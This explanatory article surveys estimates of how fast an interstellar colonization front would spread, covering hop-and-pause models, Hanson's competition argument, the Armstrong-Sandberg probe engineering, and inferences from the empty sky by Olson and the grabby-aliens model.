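# Estimated speed of an expanding interstellar colonization front

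## What front speed means and how competition affects it

An interstellar colonization front is the outer boundary of the region that a spacefaring civilization has settled. The boundary moves outward as settlements send out more settlers, and its average speed, including pauses, is the front speed, w. This speed affects how long an alien civilization would take to reach Earth and how much of the universe our descendants could reach before cosmic expansion makes the rest inaccessible. Estimates range from a few millionths of the speed of light (c) to nearly c. Nobody has settled another star, so every estimate rests on models of settlers' behavior, engineering studies of hypothetical spacecraft, or the fact that astronomers have seen no alien-occupied regions.

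The subject grew out of the Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. The Milky Way is about ten billion years old and holds some 250 billion stars. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) describe the puzzle in *Eternity in six hours*: if even a very small share of those stars had produced civilizations that spread, we should see some sign of them, but we see none.

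Front speed differs from probe speed, v, which is the speed of a single craft in flight. A probe here is a craft that can settle a new star system or galaxy and build more craft there. A front that depends on probes cannot move faster than they do, but it can move much more slowly. Over billions of light-years, the expansion of space during the trip also matters, so cosmologists use comoving distance, which is measured on a grid that expands with the universe so that galaxies keep nearly fixed positions on it.

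### Hops and pauses

Suppose that each probe flies a distance x to a new site (one hop), and that the new settlement then spends s years growing before it launches probes of its own. The flight takes x/v years. One full generation, from landing to landing, therefore takes T = s + x/v, and the front has moved x in that time:

w = x / (s + x/v)

With distances in light-years and speeds as fractions of c, times are in years. If a probe travels 10 light-years at 0.1c and the colony then pauses for 500 years, the flight lasts 100 years and the full generation, flight plus pause, lasts 600. The front therefore moves at about 0.017c, a sixth of the probe speed. If a probe instead travels 3 million light-years, roughly the distance to a neighbouring large galaxy, at 0.5c and the pause is 1,000 years, the flight lasts 6 million years. The pause adds very little to that time, so the front moves at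 almost 0.5c.

Taking the reciprocal of the same formula shows why: 1/w = 1/v + s/x. The time the front needs per light-year is the flight time per light-year plus the pause divided by the hop length. Long hops therefore reduce the pause per light-year, even when the probes are slow. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) considers hops of 100 light-years at only 0.01c with pauses of 1,000 years, and its front still moves at 10/11 of probe speed.

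The formula slightly overestimates the front's speed because it assumes every probe flies straight outward to the limit of its range. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same expression but places targets at random within range. When pauses are short, the effective hop is then about two thirds of the maximum.

### Early estimates for the galaxy

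Arguments in the 1970s and 1980s about colonizing the galaxy concerned short hops between neighbouring stars, where the pause at each colony affects the front's speed more than travel time does. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that ships at about a tenth of lightspeed would cross the Milky Way in around a million years, so the absence of visitors meant there were no other civilizations. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, replied that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed of a front, because colonies of colonies do the exploring. They described American exploration of the solar system as a fifth-order Phoenician venture, by way of Carthage, the Iberian ports and the discovery of America, with each step taking centuries or millennia.

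The wait depends on how fast a colony's population grows and how readily its people leave, and two models of this process gave results that differ by a factor of thousands. Eric Jones of Los Alamos simulated the expansion with random draws (a Monte Carlo calculation) and found it hard to get a front slower than about 10% of ship speed. At that rate, colonists in ships travelling at 0.1c would fill the galaxy in some ten million years. In Jones's *Estimates of expansion time scales*, only extreme assumptions about population growth, emigration or ship range slow or halt the spread.

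Newman and Sagan used the equations that ecologists apply to the spread of muskrats. Population grows at each site until it reaches a ceiling, and emigrants move from crowded sites towards emptier ones. The front's speed is proportional to √(Dγ), where γ is the population growth rate and D, the diffusion coefficient, combines the emigration rate with the square of the distance between habitable worlds. They set growth at 0.01% per year and assumed that a civilization launches one space city of 10,000 people each century, or about a hundred-millionth of its population per year. The front then advances by about a millionth of a parsec per year, which is roughly three millionths of c, or one kilometre per second, slower than the Voyager spacecraft. Ship speed barely affects the result, and they remark that this holds even for faster-than-light travel. A front from the nearest civilization would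 reach Earth only if that civilization lasted more than 30 million years. With zero population growth, the required lifetime rises to 13 billion years.

In hop-and-pause terms, Newman and Sagan's front pauses about three million years for every ten-light-year hop, while a front moving at a tenth of ship speed pauses about 900 years. Neither figure comes from engineering. Newman and Sagan attributed the gap to a difference in which planets send colonists, since every full planet does so in Jones's model but only worlds near the edge do in theirs. They defended their low growth rate by arguing that exponential growth outruns even a sphere expanding at lightspeed, so any lasting society must restrain it. That is a reason to expect restraint on average, but a single unrestrained lineage at the edge is enough to set the front's speed.

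Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found a different fault in earlier models, which held the stars still. Real stars drift past one another at around 30 km/s and carry any settlements with them. The fastest stars alone would spread a lasting civilization at about 100 km/s, or 0.0003c, and take it across the galaxy in some 300 million years, however slow its ships are. This is the only case in which a front can move faster than its probes. Reproduction does not limit the front much either. About 36 doublings turn one settled system into a hundred billion, so the galaxy has had time to fill unless each doubling takes more than 270 million years. The slow end of the early range therefore looks untenable for settlements that endure and keep launching ships. However, the same paper shows that settlements that die out can leave large regions empty.

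### Hanson's model of the leading edge

All of these models assume the settlers' behaviour. The economist Robin Hanson tried to derive it in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He assumed that nobody owns an empty site and that whoever lands first keeps it. He also assumed that colonists vary in their habits, pass those habits on to their daughter colonies, and act without central direction. Under those conditions, after enough generations, the colonists at the leading edge are the descendants of those who moved fastest, whatever the founders wanted.

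Speed here means distance per generation, x/T, with T = s + x/v as before. What stops colonists from launching at once and flying very far is loss. A settlement (Hanson calls the site an "oasis" and the probe a "seed") grows for s years, spends its accumulated resources on probes, and loses most of them to breakdowns and collisions with dust. The number of survivors it can expect is

survivors = resources after s years / (cost per probe × probes needed for one to survive the distance x)

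A lineage dies out if its settlements average fewer than one surviving successor. If they average more than one, the lineage could launch a little sooner or fly a little farther, pull ahead, and still persist. Some of its members will do so and become the new leading edge. This continues until each settlement at the edge leaves, on average, exactly one successor, however many probes it launches. Hanson compares this with plants, which scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up to scatter its own.

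The front speed follows from a trade-off at the margin. To extend the hop by one light-year, colonists spend 1/v extra years in flight. They also lose more probes on the way, and must stay home a little longer to build replacements. That extra stay equals the loss rate per light-year divided by the growth rate per year. At the best hop length, one more light-year takes exactly as long as the average light-year, since otherwise a longer or shorter hop would be faster. Hence

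1/w = 1/v + (in-flight loss rate per distance) / (growth rate per time)

This is the hop-and-pause formula again, except that the pause is no longer a free parameter. Competition sets s/x equal to the ratio of the loss rate to the growth rate. Both are marginal rates, with growth evaluated at launch and losses at the end of the flight.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a settlement starts with one unit of resources and grows continuously at 5% a year. A probe takes 1,000 units to build, flies at 0.5c, and survives for a mean distance of 10 light-years. The settlement cannot build a probe for its first 138 years. The longer it waits after that, the more probes it can launch at once, and the farther it can send them and still expect one to survive.

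| Years of growth before launch | Probes launched | Hop that leaves one survivor | Front speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22 | 31 light-years | 0.12c |
| 400 | about 485,000 | 131 light-years | 0.20c |
| 600 | about 11 billion | 231 light-years | 0.22c |
| no limit | – | – | 0.25c |

The last row comes from the formula: 1/w = 1/0.5 + 0.1/0.05 = 4. As long as growth stays at 5%, another year at home always raises the front speed, because the fixed cost of probes matters less and less. So colonists in this race launch only when growth begins to slow, as the site's best resources run out. Hanson proves this for the case where probes face a constant chance of loss per light-year, and suggests that such colonists would not leave our solar system in earnest until its economic growth had begun to fall. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, uses energy and matter budgets to reach a related conclusion,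 that expanding nearby at low speed is an effective way to gather resources for fast and distant launches.

Making probes more durable greatly improves their odds of surviving a hop, because survival falls off exponentially with distance. If only one plain probe in a trillion survives a given hop, halving the loss rate per light-year raises the odds to one in a million, the square root of the original probability. Halving it again raises them to one in a thousand. In the 400-year row above, colonists could spend nearly 700 times as much on each probe of double durability and break even on the same hop. If the more durable probes cost the same as plain ones, the limiting front speed would rise from 0.25c to 0.33c.

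Hanson's paper gives a rule for calculating a speed from growth, cost and loss rates, but it derives no numerical speed because it leaves those rates unspecified. With the same illustrative probes, the limit falls to 0.08c if growth at launch is 1% a year and rises to 0.45c if it is 50%. The only firm result is that the front moves more slowly than the probes.

### What the front leaves behind

The "burning" in the title refers to what happens behind the front. Settlers trying to stay at the leading edge strip whatever supports rapid growth, launch, and leave. Those who fall behind hurry after them, settling for poorer sites along the way, and do not stay to build. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and passes by the slow-burning trunks. Starlight and the mass locked inside stars might be left unused because projects to harvest them could take too long to yield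 a return. A burned region would then look oddly natural, with unused stars and a few untouched systems, but it would also have some abandoned mines and launchers, the wreckage of failed probes, and a suspicious shortage of the resources that best support quick growth. Far away there should be a "wall" of new activity. Hanson offered this in part as an answer to the Fermi question, since our solar system could be an overlooked site in a region that colonists passed through long ago.

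The desolation behind the front is the model's least secure result. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter, Hanson restated the argument without the mathematics and noted that a lineage can divert a tiny fraction of its resources to people who stay put and still keep pace at the front, because so small a diversion puts it at only a slight competitive disadvantage. Those who stay could defend a developed site with few resources and resettle the abandoned ones around them, leaving the region behind the front populated. The 1998 paper also allowed for later, slower waves that would use what the first one ignored. These changes don't affect the speed result, which concerns only the leading edge.

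### How far the assumptions hold

The most important assumption is that there are no property rights. Hanson defends it by arguing that a central authority can hardly police settlers who are moving away at a large fraction of lightspeed. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, likewise says that the first mover occupies sites free of competition. But a civilization could control expansion before anyone leaves. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson grants that a strong, stable government that kept all colonists to one standard temperament could make expansion as slow as it liked. The decisive period begins when interstellar travel first becomes possible. While the home economy is still growing and innovating quickly, richer and better-equipped pursuers can overrun any breakaway group. Once growth slows, they no longer can, and if enough varied colonists are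 far enough away by then, nobody can stop the race.

Hanson's 1998 model also assumes fixed technology. If probes keep improving, a later launch can overtake an earlier one, and the lineage with the newest design wins. Hanson expects improvement to taper off once physics is well understood and engineers have explored the possible designs. That is plausible for a front a million years old but much less so for its first few thousand years, a period Hanson identifies as a gap for later work. The model also assumes evenly spread sites and a universe that does not expand.

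Selection needs variety among colonists, habits that persist from parent to daughter colony, and many generations. Hanson allows that determination can partly replace variety, because one or two groups set on winning whatever it takes would work out the fastest strategy and, given enough generations, dominate the edge. He puts at least a 5% chance on this scenario as a whole describing at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now.

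Armstrong and Sandberg, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argue that colonization could take only a few generations. A distant galaxy is about as easy to reach as a near one, they say, because a probe only has to coast for longer between speeding up and slowing down. A civilization could therefore launch from one place directly at millions of galaxies, which they call high fan-out, and each arriving probe could do the same for the stars around it. High fan-out reaches nearly every star in two or three generations, whereas crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide in hops of 131 light-years takes more than 700. They conclude that with so few generations, colonies have little opportunity to evolve towards haste and waste, and the founders' intentions can hold throughout.

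In 2008 Hanson ruled out this possibility by assuming that no probe can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the loss rate. The illustrative probes above survive 10 light-years on average, while Armstrong and Sandberg's dust estimates imply that probes in the space between galaxies would survive nearly four billion. At that loss rate, the second term in Hanson's formula becomes negligible, competition favors long hops, and the front moves at close to probe speed. If their dust figures are right, the objection holds against gradual evolution along the front, but competition remains at the start, when several groups may aim at the same galaxies and the first to arrive takes the site.

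*Relativistic Colonization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the efficient way to colonize may resemble Hanson's picture after all. A probe that lies inert during the flight wastes that time, and must still spread across the galaxy from one landing point. A probe that gathers matter and copies itself on the way could arrive as a swarm across the whole galaxy at once. Even if it left 10,000 years after the inert probe, it could still claim most of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. Such travellers would keep reproducing and improving their craft in flight, and the fastest would get first use of whatever lay ahead, so successive generations would compete for speed as in Hanson's picture.

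A commenter objected that matter picked up along the way is standing still, and bringing it up to the probe's speed takes an enormous amount of energy. The essayist agreed, but replied that travellers could stop to restock rarely enough to average more than 0.9c. In that case they would compete mainly to make as few stops as possible. But fewer stops mean fewer chances to gather material for new copies, so stronger competition leaves fewer generations for selection to act on.

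## How fast probes could travel

When probes make very long hops, the front moves almost as fast as they do, so its speed depends on how fast a probe can fly and still stop at its destination. Armstrong and Sandberg chose 0.5c, 0.8c and 0.99c as design cases. For each speed, they calculated how heavy a probe would have to be to brake with a given kind of rocket, and they kept the combinations of speed and rocket that gave a manageable mass. The calculation does not estimate how likely anyone is to reach these speeds.

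They use exploratory engineering, the study of what machines are possible under known physics, even if no one can build them yet. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and automate any task they can perform.

### Payload and launch

The payload is a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and larger equipment from local material. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram yet builds a tree that makes more acorns. The instructions would add little mass, since DNA stores nearly 10²¹ bits per gram. But an acorn gets soil, water and air, which an asteroid lacks, so they also consider a 500-tonne replicator, based on a detailed 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself.

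If a rocket carried fuel for both speeding up and stopping, its mass ratio would have to be the square of the ratio needed for stopping alone. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore assume that the launcher stays behind and the probe carries fuel only for stopping. The launcher could be a coilgun (a long barrel of electromagnets), a laser or a particle beam, and they assume that half of its energy goes into the probe.

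Even at 40,000 times Earth's gravity, the barrel would have to be about 150 million kilometres long, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, for a probe to reach 0.8c. Breakthrough Starshot, a project announced in 2016 to send gram-scale probes past Alpha Centauri at 0.2c, planned to accelerate its sails at that rate, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. A beam would need no barrel but would have to stay focused over the same distance.

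### Braking

The probe stops with its own rocket. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change in speed, Δv, as

Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

where u is the effective exhaust speed, m₀ the mass before braking and m₁ the mass left afterwards. The exhaust speed depends on η, the fraction of the fuel's mass that the reaction turns into energy: u/c = √(2η − η²). Solving for the starting mass gives

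m₀ = m₁ exp[artanh(v/c) / (u/c)]

For fusion, Armstrong and Sandberg take η as 0.00375 and reduce it by 5% to allow for the engine and structure, which gives an exhaust speed of 0.0843c. For braking from 0.5c, the exponent is 0.549/0.0843, or about 6.5, so the probe must start with about 670 times its final mass, or 20 kg for a 30-gram replicator. Braking from 0.8c exactly doubles the exponent, which squares the mass ratio to about 450,000 and raises the starting mass to 13,600 kg. For braking from 0.99c, the starting mass would be more than a billion tonnes.

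The same calculation gives a mass of 31 tonnes for a fission rocket braking from 0.5c and 3.2 kg for an antimatter rocket braking from 0.99c. Armstrong and Sandberg round these masses up. They also consider sending a probe with no main engine to galaxies so distant that the expansion of space would remove most of its speed on the way.

| Braking | Launch speed | Launch mass with 30 g payload | Probes per galaxy | Solar output needed, 30 g payload | Solar output needed, 500 t payload |
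|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| Expansion of space | 0.99c | 1 kg | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

A probe's mass depends exponentially on its exhaust speed, so small changes in that speed can change the mass greatly. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a fission rocket extracts 90% of the energy available in its uranium, and admit that this may be their least conservative assumption. At 50%, the mass of the 31-tonne probe would increase to about 3,500 tonnes. Sandberg later used a higher fusion exhaust speed, 0.119c, which would reduce the mass of the 13,600 kg probe to about 300 kg.

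The 2013 paper does not discuss how its fuels would decay during the flight. Its fusion figure is based on deuterium and tritium, and tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so none would remain after an intergalactic flight. Deuterium and helium-3 are both stable and release slightly more energy per reaction, so the fusion estimate would still hold with that fuel. The problem is harder to fix for fission. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so most of it would decay before the end of a two-billion-year coast.

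### Dust between galaxies

At these speeds a speck of dust hits like a bomb. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a probe can survive 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade, and can repair any lesser damage. At 0.99c, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram carries that much energy. The expected number of fatal hits is the distance travelled, d, times the probe's cross-section, A, times the density of dangerous grains, ρ. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is therefore

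R = exp(d × A × ρ)

They assume the probe is folded to a cross-section of one square centimetre for the flight and estimate 2.8 × 10⁻²⁸ dangerous grains per cubic centimetre. For the farthest galaxies the exponent is about 3.4, which gives about 31 probes per galaxy, and they round this up to 40. The distance to these galaxies is 4.09 gigaparsecs (about 13 billion light-years), as the paper's table shows. The text mistakenly gives it in megaparsecs, but almost every probe would survive a trip of 4.09 megaparsecs.

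Launching 40 probes does not guarantee that one will arrive, although the paper says it does. If each probe has a 1 in 31 chance of surviving, there is about a one in four chance that all 40 fail. Launching more probes would greatly reduce that risk and take few extra resources.

An error in the dust density would be much more serious. Ten times as much dust raises the exponent to 34 and the requirement to about 7 × 10¹⁴ probes for each of the farthest galaxies. Launching that many antimatter probes at a single galaxy would take about a year of the Sun's energy output. Armstrong and Sandberg say that even leaving the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies nearest to us, would then be problematic. By their own formula, however, 40 probes would still be enough, on average, for one to travel about 1.4 billion light-years, well beyond the Local Group.

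The cross-section of one square centimetre is also optimistic for the heavier probes. A 15-tonne probe that thin would be 150 kilometres long if it had the density of water. A thicker probe would hit more grains, though 15 tonnes of material should also withstand much more than a grenade.

Dust is far denser inside galaxies, so Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching straight from the Sun may not work. They suggest launching from staging posts a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way, which would add little time on a cosmic scale.

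### Energy for the launch

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, many separate collectors orbiting the Sun, which Armstrong and Sandberg propose building out of Mercury. Work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the power would lift material into space, where automated factories would take five years to turn it into collectors. These would beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Mining would use up the planet in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Half of Mercury's mass could surround the Sun with iron half a millimetre thick.

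If the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and the launcher wastes half of that, launching 1.5 billion fusion probes, two for every galaxy within reach at 0.8c, takes the six hours in the paper's title. A 500-tonne replicator needs a probe about 17 million times heavier, which raises the launch time to 11,400 years, still very short compared with the flight.

Launch energy is proportional to the payload's mass, so if the replicator has to weigh 30 kg instead of 30 grams, the time needed to collect that energy rises from six hours to 250 days. Errors in exhaust speed or dust density change the estimate much more because both appear in exponents. Armstrong and Sandberg name these two as the most vulnerable parts of the design.

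### Sandberg's limits on speed

Sandberg asked in 2018 how fast a civilization could travel if it had perfected its technology and could turn matter completely into energy. His bounds use the Lorentz factor, γ = 1/√(1−v²/c²), which is 1 at rest and grows without limit as the speed v approaches the speed of light c. A probe of mass m has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc².

Suppose a civilization has a mass R to spend, makes a fraction f of it into probes, and converts the rest into energy to launch them. Setting the kinetic energy equal to the energy available gives

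(γ − 1) f R c² = (1 − f) R c²

so γ = 1/f, and

v = c√(1 − f²)

If half the mass becomes probes and the rest supplies the launch energy, the probes fly at 0.87c, and this rises to 0.995c if only a tenth becomes probes. As far as launch energy goes, a civilization with far more mass than it needs for probes can therefore launch them at very close to c.

Even a perfect rocket, with light as its exhaust, must begin braking with 3.7 times its final mass to stop from 0.87c, and 19.9 times to stop from 0.995c. Fusion and fission rockets need far more, so braking usually limits how fast probes with heavy payloads can travel.

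For small probes, dust may set it instead. A collision should not release more energy than it takes to break every chemical bond in the probe, or about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. This gives a maximum Lorentz factor of

γ = 1 + km / (m_dust c²)

where k is the binding energy per kilogram, m the probe's mass and m_dust the grain's. Sandberg takes 2.5 micrograms as a plausible common hazard. A grain of that size would limit a 30-gram probe to 0.13c, a 1 kg probe to 0.63c and a 5 kg probe to 0.91c. Extra mass therefore buys speed. This is also a generous bound, because a collision concentrates its energy along a cone and can wreck a probe without vaporizing all of it.

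Heating becomes a problem only at higher speeds. Interstellar gas strikes a fast probe as a beam of protons, delivering about 46 kilowatts per square metre at 0.87c. Sandberg calculates that a one-metre cube would reach 1,800 K, roughly the melting point of iron, at a Lorentz factor of about 12, or 0.997c. A one-metre rod with a cross-section of one square centimetre could reach a Lorentz factor of 96, or 0.99995c, before getting that hot, but the protons would damage its interior at much lower speeds.

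### Evidence from current engineering

Work on real interstellar probes concerns much lower speeds and much shorter trips, but it tests several of these assumptions.

The launch assumption has held up best. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman calculate in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft* (2022) that a 100-gigawatt laser array could drive a 1-gram craft to about 0.25c, or a 1 kg craft to 0.04c. A Dyson swarm would have about a quadrillion times that power. *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (2026) reports moving a sail with a laser in the laboratory and estimates how fast a version 45 centimetres across would accelerate.

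Starshot is on hold. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)*, argues that its first phase found credible solutions to the main problems, but estimates that the required laser array is about five orders of magnitude beyond the state of the art. The Scientific American article reports that Starshot would need about 100 million lasers and sail material at the scale of metres, while researchers have combined tens of lasers in the laboratory and assembled sail material at the scale of millimetres. Neither account identifies a physical barrier.

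Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculated in *The Interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* that dust could erode about half a millimetre of a probe's surface on a trip to Alpha Centauri at 0.2c. At that rate, 10,000 light-years of similar dust would remove more than a metre. The 2013 design does not account for this gradual wear. It includes only single fatal collisions, on the assumption that the probe can repair all other damage. The omission matters most inside galaxies, which strengthens the case for staging posts outside the disc.

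Shielding is also heavy for something so small. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) estimates that a craft one centimetre across needs tens of grams of protection at 0.2c, about as much as the 30-gram replicator itself. Thin sails may be less vulnerable, since London and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Hazard of Dust Impacts on Interstellar Spacecraft* (2018), found that grains pass through them with little damage. But thick structures, such as a braking rocket full of fuel, absorb all of a grain's energy. Nobody has tested any of this experimentally, even at 0.05c to 0.1c, according to Bailer-Jones (2026) in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*.

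Braking remains the hardest part. Daedalus, a fusion rocket that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, would have had an exhaust speed of 0.033c, well under half the figure in the 2013 paper. With that exhaust speed, a 30-gram payload would need a rocket of about 500 tonnes to stop from 0.5c and nearly nine billion tonnes to stop from 0.8c. Launching the whole fleet would then take about 400,000 years of the Sun's output instead of six hours. Daedalus is also far from being built. It would ignite 250 fuel pellets a second, Bailer-Jones writes, while the US National Ignition Facility has managed one or two a day, with a ten-thousandth of the energy per pellet.

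Armstrong and Sandberg left magnetic sails out of their calculations, though these could slow a probe without using fuel. A magnetic sail is a superconducting loop whose magnetic field deflects charged particles in the surrounding gas, and the reaction slows the craft. *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails* (2017) finds that such sails could work even in gas with only 0.1 particles per cubic centimetre. They brake well at high speed but weaken as the craft slows, so Perakis and Hein (2016), in *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration*, added an electric sail for the later stages.

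Bailer-Jones estimates that these structures would be tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh several tonnes or more, even with materials lighter than any now available, and so rules them out for gram-scale probes. They could still suit a replicator that would otherwise have to carry a 13.6-tonne rocket. If a sail slowed the replicator from 0.8c to 0.5c and then detached, a 20 kg rocket could do the remaining braking. The time this takes hardly matters after a flight of millions of years. *Decelerating interstellar probes with magnetic sails* (2018) names self-replicating robots as a suitable payload, though it considers craft at only 0.003c.

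No known law of physics forbids a probe from travelling at 0.5c, 0.8c or 0.99c and then stopping. Recent work has not shown, however, that anyone can build a 30-gram replicator, or a machine that still works after crossing between distant galaxies. At 0.99c, time dilation shortens a flight of seven billion years to about a billion years by the probe's own clock, but at 0.5c it makes very little difference. Voyager 1 has been flying for almost 50 years, and Bailer-Jones expects it to stop working within a few more. A fusion probe might have to start its main engine for the first time after coasting for tens of millions of times as long.

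## What the empty sky implies about speed

Engineering leaves a wide range of speeds open, but astronomy offers some further evidence. Nobody has seen a region of the sky that aliens have visibly altered, and no alien civilization appears to occupy the Milky Way. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), by the Boise State University physicist S. Jay Olson, laid the groundwork for using this evidence. It models expanding civilizations as spheres that start at random places and times and grow at a steady speed.

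### Why a fast front is hard to see

Suppose a civilization starts spreading a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of space. If its probes travel at 0.5c, they reach us a billion years after its first light does, and observers here can see it coming during that time. At 0.99c, the probes arrive only ten million years after the light. Once they take over the local resources, no new civilization like ours can arise here. Few civilizations will arise during so short an interval, so few will ever see a fast front approaching.

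Two formulas of Olson's describe this:

unoccupied fraction of space = exp(−αv³s)

expected number of visible civilizations = α(1 − v³)s

Here v is the speed of expansion as a fraction of c. Olson uses v for both front speed and probe speed because they are nearly equal when probes hop from galaxy to galaxy. The appearance rate, α, is the number of expanding civilizations that arise per unit of comoving volume per unit of time. The quantity s is a weighted past volume and is unrelated to the pause in the earlier sections. Olson calculates it by taking the volume from which light could have reached us since each past moment, weighting it by how readily advanced life was appearing at that time, and adding up the results over cosmic history.

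The cube appears because probes cover v times the distance light does in the same time, and so v³ times the volume. A civilization that started within the probes' volume would already be here, while one that started outside it, but close enough for its light to have reached us, would be visible and still on its way. At 0.5c, a visible civilization could have started in 87.5% of the weighted past volume. The share falls to 27% at 0.9c and 3% at 0.99c.

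We cannot infer the speed from our presence in unoccupied space alone, because the first formula depends only on the product αv³. Slow, common civilizations would leave as much space empty as fast, rare ones. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) considers self-spreading probes that travel at 0.1c, the earliest of which set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. They would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. At nearly c, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. By the same scaling, the figure at 0.01c is about one in a thousand. Slow travel therefore does little to explain why we find our galaxy empty, unless expansion is also very rare.

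### Estimating the appearance rate from our own date

To separate speed from rarity, Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, estimated α from when humans appeared. This relies on the self-sampling assumption, which says we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all observers of our kind. If α were very high, expanding civilizations would have filled space early on, and few civilizations like ours would have arisen as late as 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. For each speed, Olson found the values of α that would make our arrival date average, or late by one or two standard deviations, and then calculated how many expanding civilizations we should be able to see with perfect telescopes.

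| Speed | Visible civilizations if our date is average | If we are late by one standard deviation | If we are late by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 35 | 450 | 1,700 |
| 0.3c | 1.2 | 16 | 60 |
| 0.5c | 0.24 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 0.7c | 0.066 | 0.86 | 3.2 |
| 0.9c | 0.013 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

If the expected number of visible colonization fronts is E, the chance of seeing none is exp(−E). For an average date, that chance is practically zero at 0.1c, 30% at 0.3c and 79% at 0.5c. An empty sky would therefore count heavily against 0.1c but hardly at all against 0.5c. If we are late by one standard deviation, the chance at 0.5c falls to 4%.

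### The grabby-aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar model to address a different question, why humans appeared so early. Many stars will shine for trillions of years, so we might expect most advanced life to arise long after today. Hanson and colleagues propose that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any others must arise before then. These civilizations, which they call grabby, expand steadily, visibly change the regions they hold, and prevent others like us from arising there. The model has three parameters: a power n, a time constant and a speed.

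The power comes from the theory of hard steps, evolutionary transitions that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If advanced life needs n of them, the chance that a planet has completed them all by time t grows as tⁿ. On the rare planets that succeed, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, so gaps in Earth's history give a rough idea of how many there were. Earth will be habitable for complex life for about 5.4 billion years in total. The roughly 1.1 billion years that remain suggest four steps, while the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggest twelve. Hanson and colleagues use n = 6 as their middle estimate for large regions of space and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

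The time constant sets how often grabby civilizations arise. The authors estimate it by treating today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. They argue that this works even if our descendants never expand, just as someone on a strange planet could judge its gravity from how high they could jump, without actually jumping.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness" infers a high expansion speed from the empty sky. In its simulations, grabby civilizations already hold a third to a half of the universe, on average, when a new one begins. Slow ones would therefore be easy to see, and most would look much larger than the full moon. By Olson's formulas, if exactly half of space is occupied, αv³s is 0.69 and the expected number of visible civilizations is 0.69 × (1/v³ − 1). At 0.5c, the expected number is 4.9, and the chance of seeing none is 1 in 128. At 0.9c,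 the expected number falls to 0.26, and the chance of seeing none rises to 77%.

The simulations give less extreme odds because they include civilizations that begin early, when less space is occupied. At 0.5c with n = 6, at least three quarters of new civilizations can already see another. Most see none only at speeds above roughly 0.75c. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about c/3 are strongly disfavored, especially when n is high, and conclude that grabby civilizations expand at over half the speed of light.

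Many of the model's other results do not depend on this speed. The date of humanity's appearance roughly fixes when space fills up, so if civilizations expand half as fast, they must start half as far apart. Their starting dates, the share of space they hold and the time until they meet all stay the same. The model's estimate of the time until our descendants meet another civilization is about 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization's final territory does depend on speed. The estimate is about 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁷ galaxies, and halving the speed would divide it by eight. Speed also affects how many alien regions we could see, how large they would look, and how long we would wait to see the first.

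Both Olson and Hanson's group assume the front moves at a constant speed relative to nearby galaxies. This suits a front that stops and relaunches, since each new launch restores full speed. A probe that coasts all the way, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches, would slow relative to the galaxies around it as space expands. If launched at 0.5c, it would slow to about 0.28c by the time the distances between galaxies had doubled.

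### Objections to the speed estimate

In 2021, Hanson and colleagues knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. Kipping reports that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged the hard-steps model in 2025, and he thinks this weakens the grabby model. The model of expansion doesn't need hard steps, and Olson's 2015 table doesn't use them, but the speed estimate is weaker without them. In that table, if our date is average, an empty sky is unsurprising at any speed much above 0.3c.

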